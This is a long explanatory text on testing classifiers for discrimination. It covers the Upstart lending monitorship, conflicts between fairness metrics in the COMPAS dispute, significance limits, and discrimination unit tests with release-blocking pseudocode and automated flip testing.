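In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) offer a rule for when a company can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. Before starting, the company writes down *c*, the cost of training one more model, and *b*, the value it puts on reducing the disparity by one unit. It keeps retraining with random variations until the expected improvement from one more model is no greater than *c*/*b*. If a model costs $500 to train and the company values a reduction of one percentage point at $50,000,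 it can stop when the next model is expected to reduce the disparity by no more than 0.01 points. The company cannot observe the expected improvement, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability. The company can then show a court that further retraining would have achieved little.

In trials on credit and housing data, the gain from each extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was very small after fewer than ten. This greatly weakens the objection that the search would be endless. However, the guarantee covers only repeated runs of one training process. A company might do better by collecting different data or, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) suggests, by comparing different families of model instead of tuning a single one. The team should also retest the chosen model on new records, because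 the best score among 60 models is partly due to luck.

Hays and colleagues assume that the company has already decided which models are accurate enough to use. A well-funded attempt to agree on an alternative model for a real lender failed because the parties could not agree on how accurate a model had to be.

### The term missing from the Upstart agreement

Upstart, an American lending platform, uses a model that predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, partly from their education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for loans than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this but stopped grouping colleges by their average admission test scores. That December it signed a contract with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil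 rights organisation. Their *Auditing Agreement* (2020) appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

The contract set out the procedure in detail. Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million for the work, but the fee could not depend on the findings. The monitor would choose the tests after consulting both sides, report every four months and decide the final content of its reports. Upstart promised to adopt any less discriminatory alternative the monitor recommended, provided it would "maintain the Model's predictiveness" and meet the company's other legitimate needs. The contract did not define how much accuracy a model could lose and still maintain its predictiveness.

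Relman Colfax, the monitor of Upstart's lending model, found no evidence that individual variables served as close proxies for race, national origin or sex. It did find that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate. The monitor had proposed searching for alternative models when a group's rate fell below that level, and Upstart later adopted the 90% threshold, according to the final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). Upstart also accepted that an alternative must not create a substantial new gap for another group.

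The monitor then produced many alternative models by removing different combinations of variables and adjusting the training settings. The third report in the series, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), concentrates on two of them. Both raised the approval ratio for Black applicants but made larger errors than Upstart's model on the company's own confidential measure. Model 2's error was 4.8 points higher. Model 4 brought the approval ratio for every group to at least 0.90, but its error was 15.3 points higher.

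To decide whether such losses were acceptable, the monitor examined how precisely the error of Upstart's existing model could be measured. Upstart divided its loan records into equal parts, trained on all but one, tested on the remaining part and repeated this until it had tested on each. The results varied between parts, and with five parts the standard error of the average was 10 points, meaning the average on similar new data had about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the measured figure. The monitor called this range the uncertainty interval. It reasoned that Upstart had accepted any performance within the range when it launched its own model, so an alternative whose average error fell inside it should be acceptable too. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

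Upstart compared the two models directly on each part of the data and calculated the uncertainty of the difference. A hypothetical example shows how much the two rules differ.

| Part of the data | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 483 | 3 |
| 2 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 3 | 500 | 504 | 4 |
| 4 | 510 | 513 | 3 |
| 5 | 520 | 525 | 5 |
| Average | 500 | 504 | 4 |
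| Standard error | 7.1 | | 0.4 |

The monitor's interval runs from about 493 to 507. The alternative's average of 504 lies inside it, so under the monitor's rule the lender should adopt the alternative. Under Upstart's rule the lender should reject it, because it is worse on all five parts and the average difference of 4 is about nine times its standard error.

Upstart's method is the better way to tell which model is more accurate. Some parts of the data are harder to predict than others, but they are hard for both models, so comparing the models directly cancels this out. The monitor had the better argument about how to use the result, because a real loss of accuracy can be too small to matter. It tested this by comparing an alternative model with a baseline model on loans from early 2019, after the period that supplied most of the training data. The alternative had been 8.9 points worse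 on records from the training period but was only 0.4 points worse on the later loans. The monitor warned that information from the later loans had influenced its choice of variables, so the test was not fully independent.

Upstart could object to Model 2 on financial grounds. If Upstart's existing model was exactly right, Model 2 would reduce the expected profits of the investors who fund the loans by about 3.6%. Upstart would earn more in fees, because 3.7% more applicants would accept a loan, but it could lose investors if their returns disappointed them. The monitor considered the assumption that the existing model was exactly right false, because the model seemed to overestimate defaults.

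Neither rule measures how much loss of accuracy a lender can tolerate. The monitor's interval depends on how the tester divides the data. Using 15 parts instead of five would have shrunk it from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would only just have passed. A lender with few records would have a wide interval and would have to accept a large loss. Under Upstart's rule, by contrast, a lender with enough data can reject the fairer model because of a trivial loss. Some other lenders, according to Relman Colfax, simply accept a fixed drop in a standard accuracy measure, for example 5%. Some choose the same drop that they would tolerate in an ageing model before rebuilding it. The two sides could have written a figure like that into the contract in December 2020, when neither knew which models it would let through.

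Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so nobody had to decide whether to adopt Model 2. The monitor asked the company to apply the uncertainty interval to future models, and Upstart declined. The contract provided no way to settle this disagreement. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the advocacy groups could end the agreement and regain their right to sue under the lending laws, but they had promised not to go to court to enforce the contract itself. The disagreement was still unresolved when the monitorship ended in March 2024. Upstart did adopt most of the other recommendations, including tests before every model update.

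In its final report, Relman Colfax warned that a lender that insists on exactly equal performance will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, so its testing may become "window-dressing". The firm had often seen alternatives do somewhat worse on the measure developers had used to build the original model. This qualifies the claim that an equally good, less discriminatory model almost always exists. Whether that claim holds for a particular lender depends largely on what the lender counts as equally good, so a duty to search for fairer models would achieve little without a figure for the acceptable loss in performance.

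### When a team may change the standard

A team that sets its standard before testing may choose a bad metric or an impractical limit, because that is when it knows least about the system. It can find some of these mistakes by applying the standard to the process the classifier will replace, such as recruiters' decisions from last year, before anyone has seen the new model's results. To correct the rest, it needs a procedure for reopening the standard.

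The Upstart contract had a good rule for changing tests. The monitor could change its methods at any time, but it had to consult the parties first, and the new tests applied only from the next reporting period. This prevented anyone from using a revised test to turn an existing failure into a pass. A team can do the same by applying changes only to later tests and keeping the old results on file. The standard should also list the events that justify reopening it. These could include several of the events that oblige Earnest to retest its models, such as a credible complaint or new guidance from a regulator.

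A change in the people the classifier judges is another good reason to revise the standard. In a second experiment, Black and colleagues trained models on mortgage data from one area of Boston and tested them on another. The gap between men and women in the logistic regression model grew from 8.7 to 30.6 percentage points. A lender that expands into a new area may need to add groups to its standard or require fresh test data.

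A failed test is a poor reason by itself to change the standard, but it can expose a real mistake in it. Suppose the screen passes one applicant from a group of eight, when passing two would have matched the comparison group's rate. That difference of one applicant produces a ratio of 0.50, so the team probably should have set a minimum group size. It can set one for future tests, provided it reports the original failure, explains the change and leaves the decision to someone who did not build the model.

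The 2026 federal rule against disparate impact liability in credit weakens the monitor's prediction that a court would have favoured Model 2 for personal loans. A lender could reasonably reconsider its standard for that reason, but it would also have to check the law of each state where it lends. In Massachusetts, the attorney general still expects lenders to run the tests.

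## Choosing the metric and the limit

A team that has agreed on what counts as discrimination still needs to choose a metric for it and a limit on that metric. A classifier can look fair on one metric and unfair on another. Suppose an employer uses a classifier to screen the résumés of 1,000 applicants, then has assessors interview all of them to find out who was qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
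|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified | 300 (50%) | 160 (40%) |
| Selected | 180 (30%) | 84 (21%) |
| Selected and qualified | 150 | 70 |
| Selected but not qualified | 30 | 14 |

The share of a group that is qualified is its base rate, here 50% for A and 40% for B.

### Comparing selection rates

In the formulas below, *r* is a group's selection rate, *m* its average score and *s* the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they vary.

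| Metric | Formula | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | *r*A − *r*B | 9 points | How many more people in every 100 does the screen select from A? |
| Adverse impact ratio | *r*B / *r*A | 0.70 | How does B's chance compare with A's? |
| Normalised difference | (*r*A − *r*B) / largest possible gap | 0.20 | How close does the screen come to shutting B out? |
| Conditional mean difference | *r*A − *r*B among applicants who share a characteristic *x* | Depends on *x* | Do similar applicants have the same chance? |
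| Standardised mean difference | (*m*A − *m*B) / *s* | Needs scores | How far apart are the groups before anyone sets a cut-off? |

An employer can calculate the mean difference and the ratio without knowing who was qualified. Both fit the first step of an American disparate impact claim. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) considers selection rates a likely choice for courts, because the four-fifths rule and New York City's audit law use them. Ethically, equal selection rates make the most sense where society wants groups to share an opportunity, such as jobs or university places. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds equal rates hard to justify for predicting crime, where they would mean labelling the same share of each group as dangerous.

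The normalised difference divides the gap between two groups' selection rates by the largest gap possible given the number of places. If all 264 people the screen selected had come from group A, A's rate would have been 44% and B's zero, so the actual gap of 9 points is about 20% of the largest possible one. In general, the largest possible gap is the smaller of P(selected)/P(A) and P(rejected)/P(B), where each P is a share of all applicants. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, recommends this metric, and *Conscientious Classification* repeats the recommendation for data scientists.

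The standardised mean difference suits scores and prices. If group A averages 58 points, group B averages 52 and the standard deviation is 20, the result is 6/20 = 0.30. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* lists a measure of this kind among the usual metrics in American housing, alongside the adverse impact ratio.

### Comparing accuracy

Four other metrics take account of who was qualified.

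| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Selected and qualified / all qualified | 50% | 43.75% | Do qualified people have the same chance? |
| False positive rate | Selected but unqualified / all unqualified | 10% | 5.8% | Do unqualified people have the same chance? |
| Precision | Selected and qualified / all selected | 83.3% | 83.3% | Is a selected applicant from either group equally likely to be qualified? |
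| Calibration | Qualified people with score *s* / all people with score *s* | Needs scores | Needs scores | Does a score mean the same in both groups? |

The screen is equally precise for both groups, so recruiters have no reason to trust its choices from one group more than the other. But it finds 50% of A's qualified applicants and only 43.75% of B's. At A's rate, it would have selected 80 qualified people from group B instead of 70. The vendor could truthfully advertise equal precision even though those ten people lost an interview.

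How much a gap in false positive rates matters depends on what happens to the people the classifier selects. A harmless defendant whom a court's software marks as dangerous may go to jail, whereas an unqualified applicant who gets an interview benefits from the mistake. In hiring, the more harmful mistake is to reject someone qualified.

A score of 0.8 is calibrated if 80% of the people who receive it in each group are qualified. Calibration does not guarantee equal precision, which is the share of selected applicants who are qualified. If most of group A's selected applicants score 0.9 and most of group B's score 0.75, about 90% of A's selected applicants and 75% of B's will be qualified.

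Most employers never learn which rejected applicants were qualified, so they can calculate precision but not true or false positive rates. An employer that reports only what it can measure would therefore compare groups only on precision, the one measure on which this screen looks perfect.

### Why different base rates put the metrics in conflict

The qualified people whom the screen selects make up 25% of group A. We can calculate that figure in two ways, from the base rate *p* or from the selection rate *r*:

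*p* × true positive rate = *r* × precision

For group A, 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.3 × 0.833 both come to 0.25. If the developers improve the screen until both groups have the same true positive rate and the same precision, only *p* and *r* can still differ. The ratio of the selection rates must then equal the ratio of the base rates, 40/50 = 0.80. To get equal selection rates, the employer would have to let precision or the true positive rate differ between the groups.

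The same reasoning works for the unqualified people whom the screen selects:

(1 − *p*) × false positive rate = *r* × (1 − precision)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives the relationship on which Chouldechova based her result:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If precision and the true positive rate are each equal across two groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The only useful exceptions are when the base rates are equal or the screen never selects anyone unqualified.

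The next table keeps group A's results fixed and shows what would have to happen in group B to make different pairs of metrics equal.

| Equal in both groups | Selected from B | Of them, qualified | Ratio | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only (the original screen) | 84 | 70 | 0.70 | 83.3% | 43.75% | 5.8% |
| Precision and true positive rate | 96 | 80 | 0.80 | 83.3% | 50% | 6.7% |
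| True and false positive rates | 104 | 80 | 0.87 | 76.9% | 50% | 10% |
| Precision and selection rate | 120 | 100 | 1.00 | 83.3% | 62.5% | 8.3% |

Developers may be unable to build some of these screens. Lowering the cut-off for group B would select more people from it but would usually reduce precision. Using a lower cut-off for one group also risks a disparate treatment claim.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They wanted scores that were calibrated in each group, with the same average for qualified people in both groups and the same average for unqualified people in both. Call those averages *y* and *x*. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of qualified people, so the average score equals the base rate:

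*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*

If qualified people average 0.7, unqualified people must average 0.3 in group A but 0.2 in group B. Both averages can match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with qualified people averaging 1 and unqualified people averaging 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can hold approximately only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. These limits apply to scores from human judges as well as software.

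Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, start from groups with the same true and false positive rates. The gap in selection rates is then

(*p*A − *p*B) × (true positive rate − false positive rate),

which is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 points, in the third row of the table. If base rates differ, the gap disappears only when qualified and unqualified people have the same chance, as in a lottery. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, advise checking base rates before relying on equal selection rates.

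Base rates may be wrong, however. If the assessors had unfairly failed 40 people in group B, its true base rate would be 50%, the same as A's, and the conflict would come from the assessors' prejudice. Adjusting the data does not always fix this. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to make the base rates equal. The usual metrics then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

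### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became famous in 2016 because of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked whether the defendants had been arrested again within two years, counting medium and high scores as predictions of rearrest. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
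|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, among those not rearrested | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low score, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold the tool, replied that precision (the third row) was about the same for both groups, and other researchers found the scores well calibrated. The two sides were using different metrics. The first row matters most to a defendant who will not reoffend, and the third to a judge deciding how much to trust a high score.

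In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. Chouldechova's equation shows how this difference affects false positive rates. If COMPAS had been as precise for white defendants as for Black defendants, and had missed the same share of those later rearrested, its false positive rate would still have been lower for white defendants (27%) than for Black defendants (45%).

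Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping precision equal, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, up from 28%. She suggested that in some cases it may be better to let precision differ, for example by using different cut-offs.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the reporters had kept people scored after 1 April 2014 only if they were rearrested. The data therefore included 998 too many reoffenders, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This affects precision, and as a result the base rates of 51% and 39% are probably too high. It does not change the false positive rates, because these count only people who were not rearrested, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

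Neither side could measure actual reoffending. In 2015, American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates will differ even if the groups offend at the same rate.

### Which factors to control for

As in the driving-licence example, an employer may defend a gap by pointing to a relevant difference between the groups. The conditional mean difference tests that defence. Suppose the 1,000 applicants differ in experience as follows.

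| | Selected from A | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more years' experience | 150 of 300 (50%) | 55 of 110 (50%) |
| Less experience | 30 of 300 (10%) | 29 of 290 (10%) |

The difference is zero in both rows, so experience accounts for the whole gap. When the rates within each row differ, a tester can still estimate how much of the gap the factor explains. In a method described by Žliobaitė, the tester averages the two groups' selection rates in each row, multiplies that average by the share of group A in that row minus the share of group B, and adds the results. Here that gives 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.275) + 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.725) = 0.09, the full 9 points.

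This clears the screen of discrimination only if the job requires five years' experience. Group B has 160 qualified applicants but only 110 experienced ones, so at least 50 of its applicants can do the job without that experience. The screen passes a smaller share of B's qualified applicants than of A's, and the conditional metric doesn't show this.

In the extreme case, a control can hide discrimination completely. Suppose a bank's Black applicants all live in one neighbourhood and its white applicants all live in another, and the bank rejects everyone from the first and accepts everyone from the second. Žliobaitė points out that comparing each applicant with near neighbours will show perfectly consistent treatment. The same thing happens if a tester controls for the classifier's own score, since everyone with the same score gets the same decision.

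Leaving out a factor can also hide discrimination. Imagine that a screen selects 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, but 40 of the men and 70 of the women are experienced. If it selects 20 of the experienced men (50%) and 28 of the experienced women (40%), women are less likely to be selected than men with the same experience, even though the totals are equal.

Income is harder to judge. *Conscientious Classification* gives the example of a gap in loan approvals between men and women that disappears after controlling for income and credit score. Income affects people's ability to repay, so a lender has a good reason to use it. But if some women earn less because their employers underpay them, controlling for income also removes the effect of that discrimination from the measured gap. It makes sense to report the gap both with and without the control, and to accept income as a justification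 only as far as it predicts repayment.

Controlling for other variables can explain part of a gap, as it did with COMPAS. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova controlled for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the ratio was still 1.72. That adjustment may have removed too much of the gap, because criminal records depend partly on policing.

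No statistical method can decide which people are similar enough to compare. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that treating similar people similarly requires an outside definition of similarity, and that people rarely agree on one.

### Statistical and practical significance

A gap may be due to chance. The usual check divides the difference in selection rates by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference:

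*z* = (*r*A − *r*B) / √[*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)],

where *r* is the selection rate for everyone together and *n* is the number of applicants in a group. By convention, a result above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one that extreme only about 5% of the time.

For the 1,000 applicants, *z* is about 3.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If a smaller employer selects 18 of 60 applicants from group A and 8 of 40 from group B, the rates are 30% and 20%. That gap is slightly larger, but *z* is only about 1.1, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 27 points in A's favour to 7 points in B's. The smaller employer has too few applicants to tell whether its screen is fair, and should combine several months' data or test the screen on past applications.

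With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If a company selects 30.0% of 100,000 men and 29.4% of 100,000 women, *z* is about 2.9, although the ratio is 0.98. The company can be fairly sure the gap is real and still decide it is too small to act on. This judgment about practical significance depends on the harm. A gap of 0.6 points means 600 fewer women selected, which matters more if they lost jobs than if they missed an advertisement.

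Small samples also make fixed limits unreliable. If every applicant has a 26% chance of passing a screen, and 60 applicants are from group A and 40 from group B, B's selection rate will fall below four fifths of A's by chance about a quarter of the time. With 600 and 400 applicants, this happens about 2% of the time.

### What limits of 0.80 and 0.90 miss

The 0.80 limit comes from the American agencies' four-fifths rule, and 0.90 is the level at which Upstart's monitor proposed looking for alternative models. Neither limit follows from a statistical theorem. In the example, the employer would have to select 12 more people from group B to reach 0.80 and 24 more to reach 0.90. A screen with equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups would score exactly 0.80, because that is the ratio of their base rates. An employer that adopts 0.90 is therefore deciding to accept only part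 of the difference in qualifications as an excuse for unequal selection rates.

A ratio also gives a misleading impression when selection rates are very high or very low.

| Selection rates for A and B | Adverse impact ratio | Difference | B's rejection rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 90% | 0.92 | 8 points | 5.0 |
| 30% and 21% | 0.70 | 9 points | 1.13 |
| 1% and 0.7% | 0.70 | 0.3 points | 1.003 |

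The first screen passes both limits even though it rejects people from group B five times as often. The third fails both over a difference of three people in every thousand.

The four-fifths rule can miss complete favouritism. Suppose 100 people from group A and 900 from group B apply for 900 places, and the employer accepts everyone from A before considering anyone from B. It then accepts 800 people from B, or 89%, so the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.89, which passes the rule. The difference in rates is only 11 percentage points, but the normalised difference is 1, its maximum.

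Žliobaitė tested several metrics on artificial data with known amounts of discrimination, using 10,000 people at a time and averaging 100 runs. Ratios exaggerated discrimination when few people were selected, and the mean difference understated it when the groups were very unequal in size. The normalised difference tracked the true level best. But she simulated discrimination by moving members of the favoured group to the top of a ranking, which is close to what the normalised difference measures, and this gave it an advantage in the test. The normalised difference is also harder to explain to a manager or a judge.

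A limit works better if it combines a ratio with a difference and a minimum number of people. For example, a team could investigate any ratio below 0.90 or any difference above 5 points, and withhold judgment on groups with too few applicants for a reliable result. The first three screens in the table would then need an explanation, but the team could resolve the third quickly by looking at the difference.

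### Matching the metric to the law

*Conscientious Classification* recommends first identifying the relevant legal concept of discrimination, then choosing the metric that best fits it. For disparate treatment, a tester can change only the protected attribute and see whether the decision changes. For disparate impact in the United States, the adverse impact ratio and a significance test help establish the disparity. The conditional mean difference is more relevant to the employer's defence because it shows whether a requirement accounts for the gap. A gap in true positive rates is especially hard to defend because the people it affects could do the job.

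European law fits this approach less well. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, studied the case law of the European Court of Justice and of national courts and found no consistent metric or threshold. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and how large a gap is too large. Wachter and her colleagues call this "contextual equality" and consider it a strength, because a small gap in access to something essential may matter more than a large gap elsewhere. If software applied a fixed limit, developers would decide how large a gap is too large instead of judges.

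They also see a danger in leaving the choice entirely open, since companies could then pick whichever metric makes them look best. They propose a standard piece of evidence, conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, both overall and among people with similar characteristics. In the example, group B makes up 43% of those rejected and 32% of those accepted. Among experienced applicants, it makes up 27% of both. A judge would see both comparisons and decide whether experience was a good enough reason for the gap. The proposal standardises the calculation, but people still have to choose which characteristics to include, and a company could choose those that make its gap disappear.

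More recent work also treats metrics as evidence for a court to interpret. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explains that under EU law a court may find a system discriminatory even if it passes a fairness metric, or accept a disadvantage that is justified. The paper still recommends metrics for finding risks. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that discrimination cases traditionally depend on a causal link between the rule and the disadvantage, which AI models often do not provide. Group averages also reveal little about individuals. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that an adverse impact ratio cannot explain why a screen rejected a particular applicant.

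Some of the disagreement is about the purpose of the law. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) contrasts anti-classification, the principle that decisions should not depend on protected attributes, with anti-subordination. Under anti-subordination, the law should break down hierarchies between groups, even if that means taking those attributes into account. Someone who favors anti-classification may be satisfied if equally experienced people have equal chances, while someone who favors anti-subordination will also want to know why group B had less opportunity to gain experience.

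A company that operates in several countries can prepare for these different approaches by keeping the underlying counts as well as its chosen metric. A court or regulator can then calculate the comparison it needs from the numbers of applicants, selections and qualified people in each group, broken down by the factors it considers relevant. Calculating calibration or the standardised mean difference also requires the classifier's scores.

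## Discrimination unit tests, step by step

A unit test is a small automatic check on one piece of a program. Suppose a function calculates an applicant's years of experience from the dates on a résumé. The test gives it January 2015 and January 2020 and checks that it returns 5. The programmer knows the right answer in advance, and the test gives the same result every time on the same code, so she can run it after each change to see whether she has broken anything.

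Nobody knows what score a résumé screen ought to give each applicant, and one rejected woman is weak evidence about how the screen treats women in general. The tester has to put many applicants through the screen, calculate a rate for each group and compare the rates with the limit in the agreed standard. The result is an estimate, so it can cross the limit by chance, especially in small groups. It can also change even if the code stays the same. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) compares training a model to compiling a program, the step that turns source code into something a computer can run. The training data is part of a learned model's source, so it needs tests too.

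### Three tests before training

*Conscientious Classification* places three tests before training, when data scientists usually explore their data. A fourth test examines the finished system's decisions. The guide leaves the limits to each team's standard, so those in this table are only examples.

| Test | Input | Calculation | Limit | If the result is outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Past records, with outcomes and the protected attribute | The agreed metric, for the target and for each event combined in it | Ratio of at least 0.90 | Choose another target or repair the data |
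| Features | Every feature and the protected attribute | The correlation of each feature with the attribute | No more than 0.3 | Document the feature, then justify it or drop it |
| Group size | The protected attributes | The number of people in each group and each combination of groups | At least 200 | Collect more records or withhold judgment |
| Decisions | Records the model has never seen | The agreed metric, for the model's decisions | Ratio of at least 0.90 and a gap of no more than 5 points | Block the release |

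The first test matters most when a target combines several events. The guide's example is a model that predicts whether an applicant will get a job and stay for two years. Suppose the employer's records look like this.

| | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,000 | 2,000 | |
| Hired | 300 (15%) | 280 (14%) | 0.93 |
| Stayed two years, among those hired | 240 (80%) | 154 (55%) | 0.69 |
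| Hired and stayed two years | 240 (12%) | 154 (7.7%) | 0.64 |

The combined target fails, but the team needs the separate tests to see why. Hiring passes and retention fails, so the employer should find out why women leave before it trains a model to treat them as bad prospects. A combined target can also hide disparities that offset each other. If the employer hired 12% of men and 18% of women, and 75% of those men but only 50% of those women stayed, 9% of each sex would meet the combined target, giving a ratio of 1.00.

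The feature test finds simple proxies, such as attendance at a women's college, but can miss rare ones and combinations of features. A team can catch more of these by training a second classifier to predict each applicant's sex from all the features, as Parasurama and Sedoc did with résumés. A high correlation between a feature and sex is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove the feature is discriminatory, since experience, for example, may differ between men and women and still predict good work.

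Counting the people in each group shows where the model will have little data to learn from and where later results will be unreliable. Groups defined by more than one trait get small quickly. Of 10,000 applicants, 600 might be disabled and 400 over sixty, but only about 24 would be both if the two traits were unrelated.

### A check that can block a release

For the fourth test, the team needs records it set aside before training, because a model can look better on records it was trained on. The team scores the people in these records, applies the cut-off and compares the groups. The following pseudocode does this for a screen that passes or rejects applicants.

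```
function may_release(decisions, standard):
    problems = empty list
    rates = empty table

    for each group in standard.groups:
        members = people in decisions who belong to group
        if number of members < standard.minimum_count:
            add (group, "too few people") to problems
        else:
            rates[group] = share of members who passed

    best = highest rate in rates
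    for each group in rates:
        if rates[group] / best < standard.minimum_ratio
           or best - rates[group] > standard.maximum_gap:
            add (group, "gap too large") to problems

    save model version, date, rates and problems
    return true only if problems is empty
```

With the example limits, the screen that passed 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women fails on both the ratio and the gap. The retrained version, which passed 255 women, has an acceptable gap of 4.5 points, but its ratio of 0.85 still fails. The release goes ahead once the screen passes 270 women.

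If nobody has recorded the protected attribute, every group has zero members, and the code deliberately blocks the release in this case too. A carelessly written check would find no groups to compare, report no problems and let the model through.

Each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm. If ten fair comparisons each had an independent 2% chance of failing, at least one would fail 18% of the time. The standard should therefore specify in advance what happens after a narrow failure, such as a single retest on a larger set of new records. Otherwise a team under pressure may repeat the test until the classifier passes.

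Breck and colleagues recommend two kinds of limit for each part of the data, one absolute and one on the change since the last release. A discrimination test needs both. Suppose each new model may score at most 0.02 below its predecessor, and the adverse impact ratio falls by 0.01 with every release. Every model passes that limit, but after ten releases the ratio has fallen from 0.99 to 0.89. An absolute limit of 0.90 would catch the decline. Breck and colleagues also want an automated system to "either bless the model or veto it" before it reaches users.

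"The ML Test Score" is a checklist of 28 tests for production systems at Google. In the one test that covers discrimination, teams look for features that correlate with protected groups and compare predictions between groups. In interviews with 36 Google teams, a speech team said its system could not be biased because it received only "vectors of numbers". The interviewers asked whether the system worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English. After a long pause, the team agreed that it had not considered this.

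But the checklist's scoring gives discrimination too little weight. Each of its four sections has seven tests worth up to one point each, and a system's final score is its lowest section total. A team that skips the discrimination test can still get 6 in that section, and anything above 5 counts as "exceptional". A test meant to prevent unlawful decisions should be able to stop a release, whatever the other scores.

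### Changing only the protected attribute

The flip test asks whether the protected attribute itself affects the decision. The tester takes a set of realistic records, runs each through the classifier with the attribute set to one value, then changes only that attribute and runs it again. If *x* is everything else in the record and *s* is the attribute, the result is the average of

*f*(*x*, *s* = 1) − *f*(*x*, *s* = 0).

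*Conscientious Classification* calls it "rather trivial" to compare a classifier's decisions for two people who differ only in race or sex, provided the tester knows all the inputs. Past records alone rarely allow this comparison, since few pairs of people match in everything else. With a classifier, the tester can create the matching person by copying a record and changing only race or sex.

According to the guide, the condition about inputs often fails when managers interview candidates and enter a score. If an interviewer marked a woman down because of her sex, changing "female" to "male" in the record leaves the low mark in place, and the flip test misses the prejudice.

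Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If changing "male" to "female" makes ten applicants in a hundred lose an interview and ten others gain one, the average difference is zero, yet sex has decided the outcome for 20% of them. A tester should report how many decisions changed as well as the average.

A model that never receives the attribute always passes the flip test, because there is nothing to change, but it can still produce a disparity. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes a lender that considers only income and savings in a population where older people have more of both. In a simpler version, the lender approves everyone with at least $10,000 in savings.

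| Applicants | Have $10,000 in savings | Approved | Decisions that change with the recorded age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people under 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 people over 40 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The flip test shows no disparate treatment, but the adverse impact ratio is 0.50. Savings may be a good reason to approve a loan, but the lender will not know it has a disparity to justify unless it also compares approval rates. A team that runs only the flip test has tested for disparate treatment but not for disparate impact.

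Some testers change related features along with the attribute. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) does this in one of its procedures. For example, a record changed from male to female would no longer describe the person as a husband. It is hard to decide which related features to change. If a tester also lowered a younger applicant's savings to a level typical of that age, the lender's rule would start to fail the test. Whether it should fail depends on which causes of the difference in savings the team considers legitimate, so the standard has to specify those causes.

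### Software that writes its own tests

In 2017 Galhotra and colleagues automated the flip test in a program called Themis. The user describes the valid inputs, such as the possible values for race, income and employment. Themis generates random records, changes the protected attribute in each and counts how often the decision changes. It stops when the margin of error is small enough. It doesn't need a list of correct decisions, because two records that differ only in race should get the same decision, whatever that decision is.

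Themis can also test combinations of attributes. If software discriminates by race more than the limit allows, it must also do so by race and sex together, so Themis skips the larger combination. Such shortcuts reduced the number of tests by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on average.

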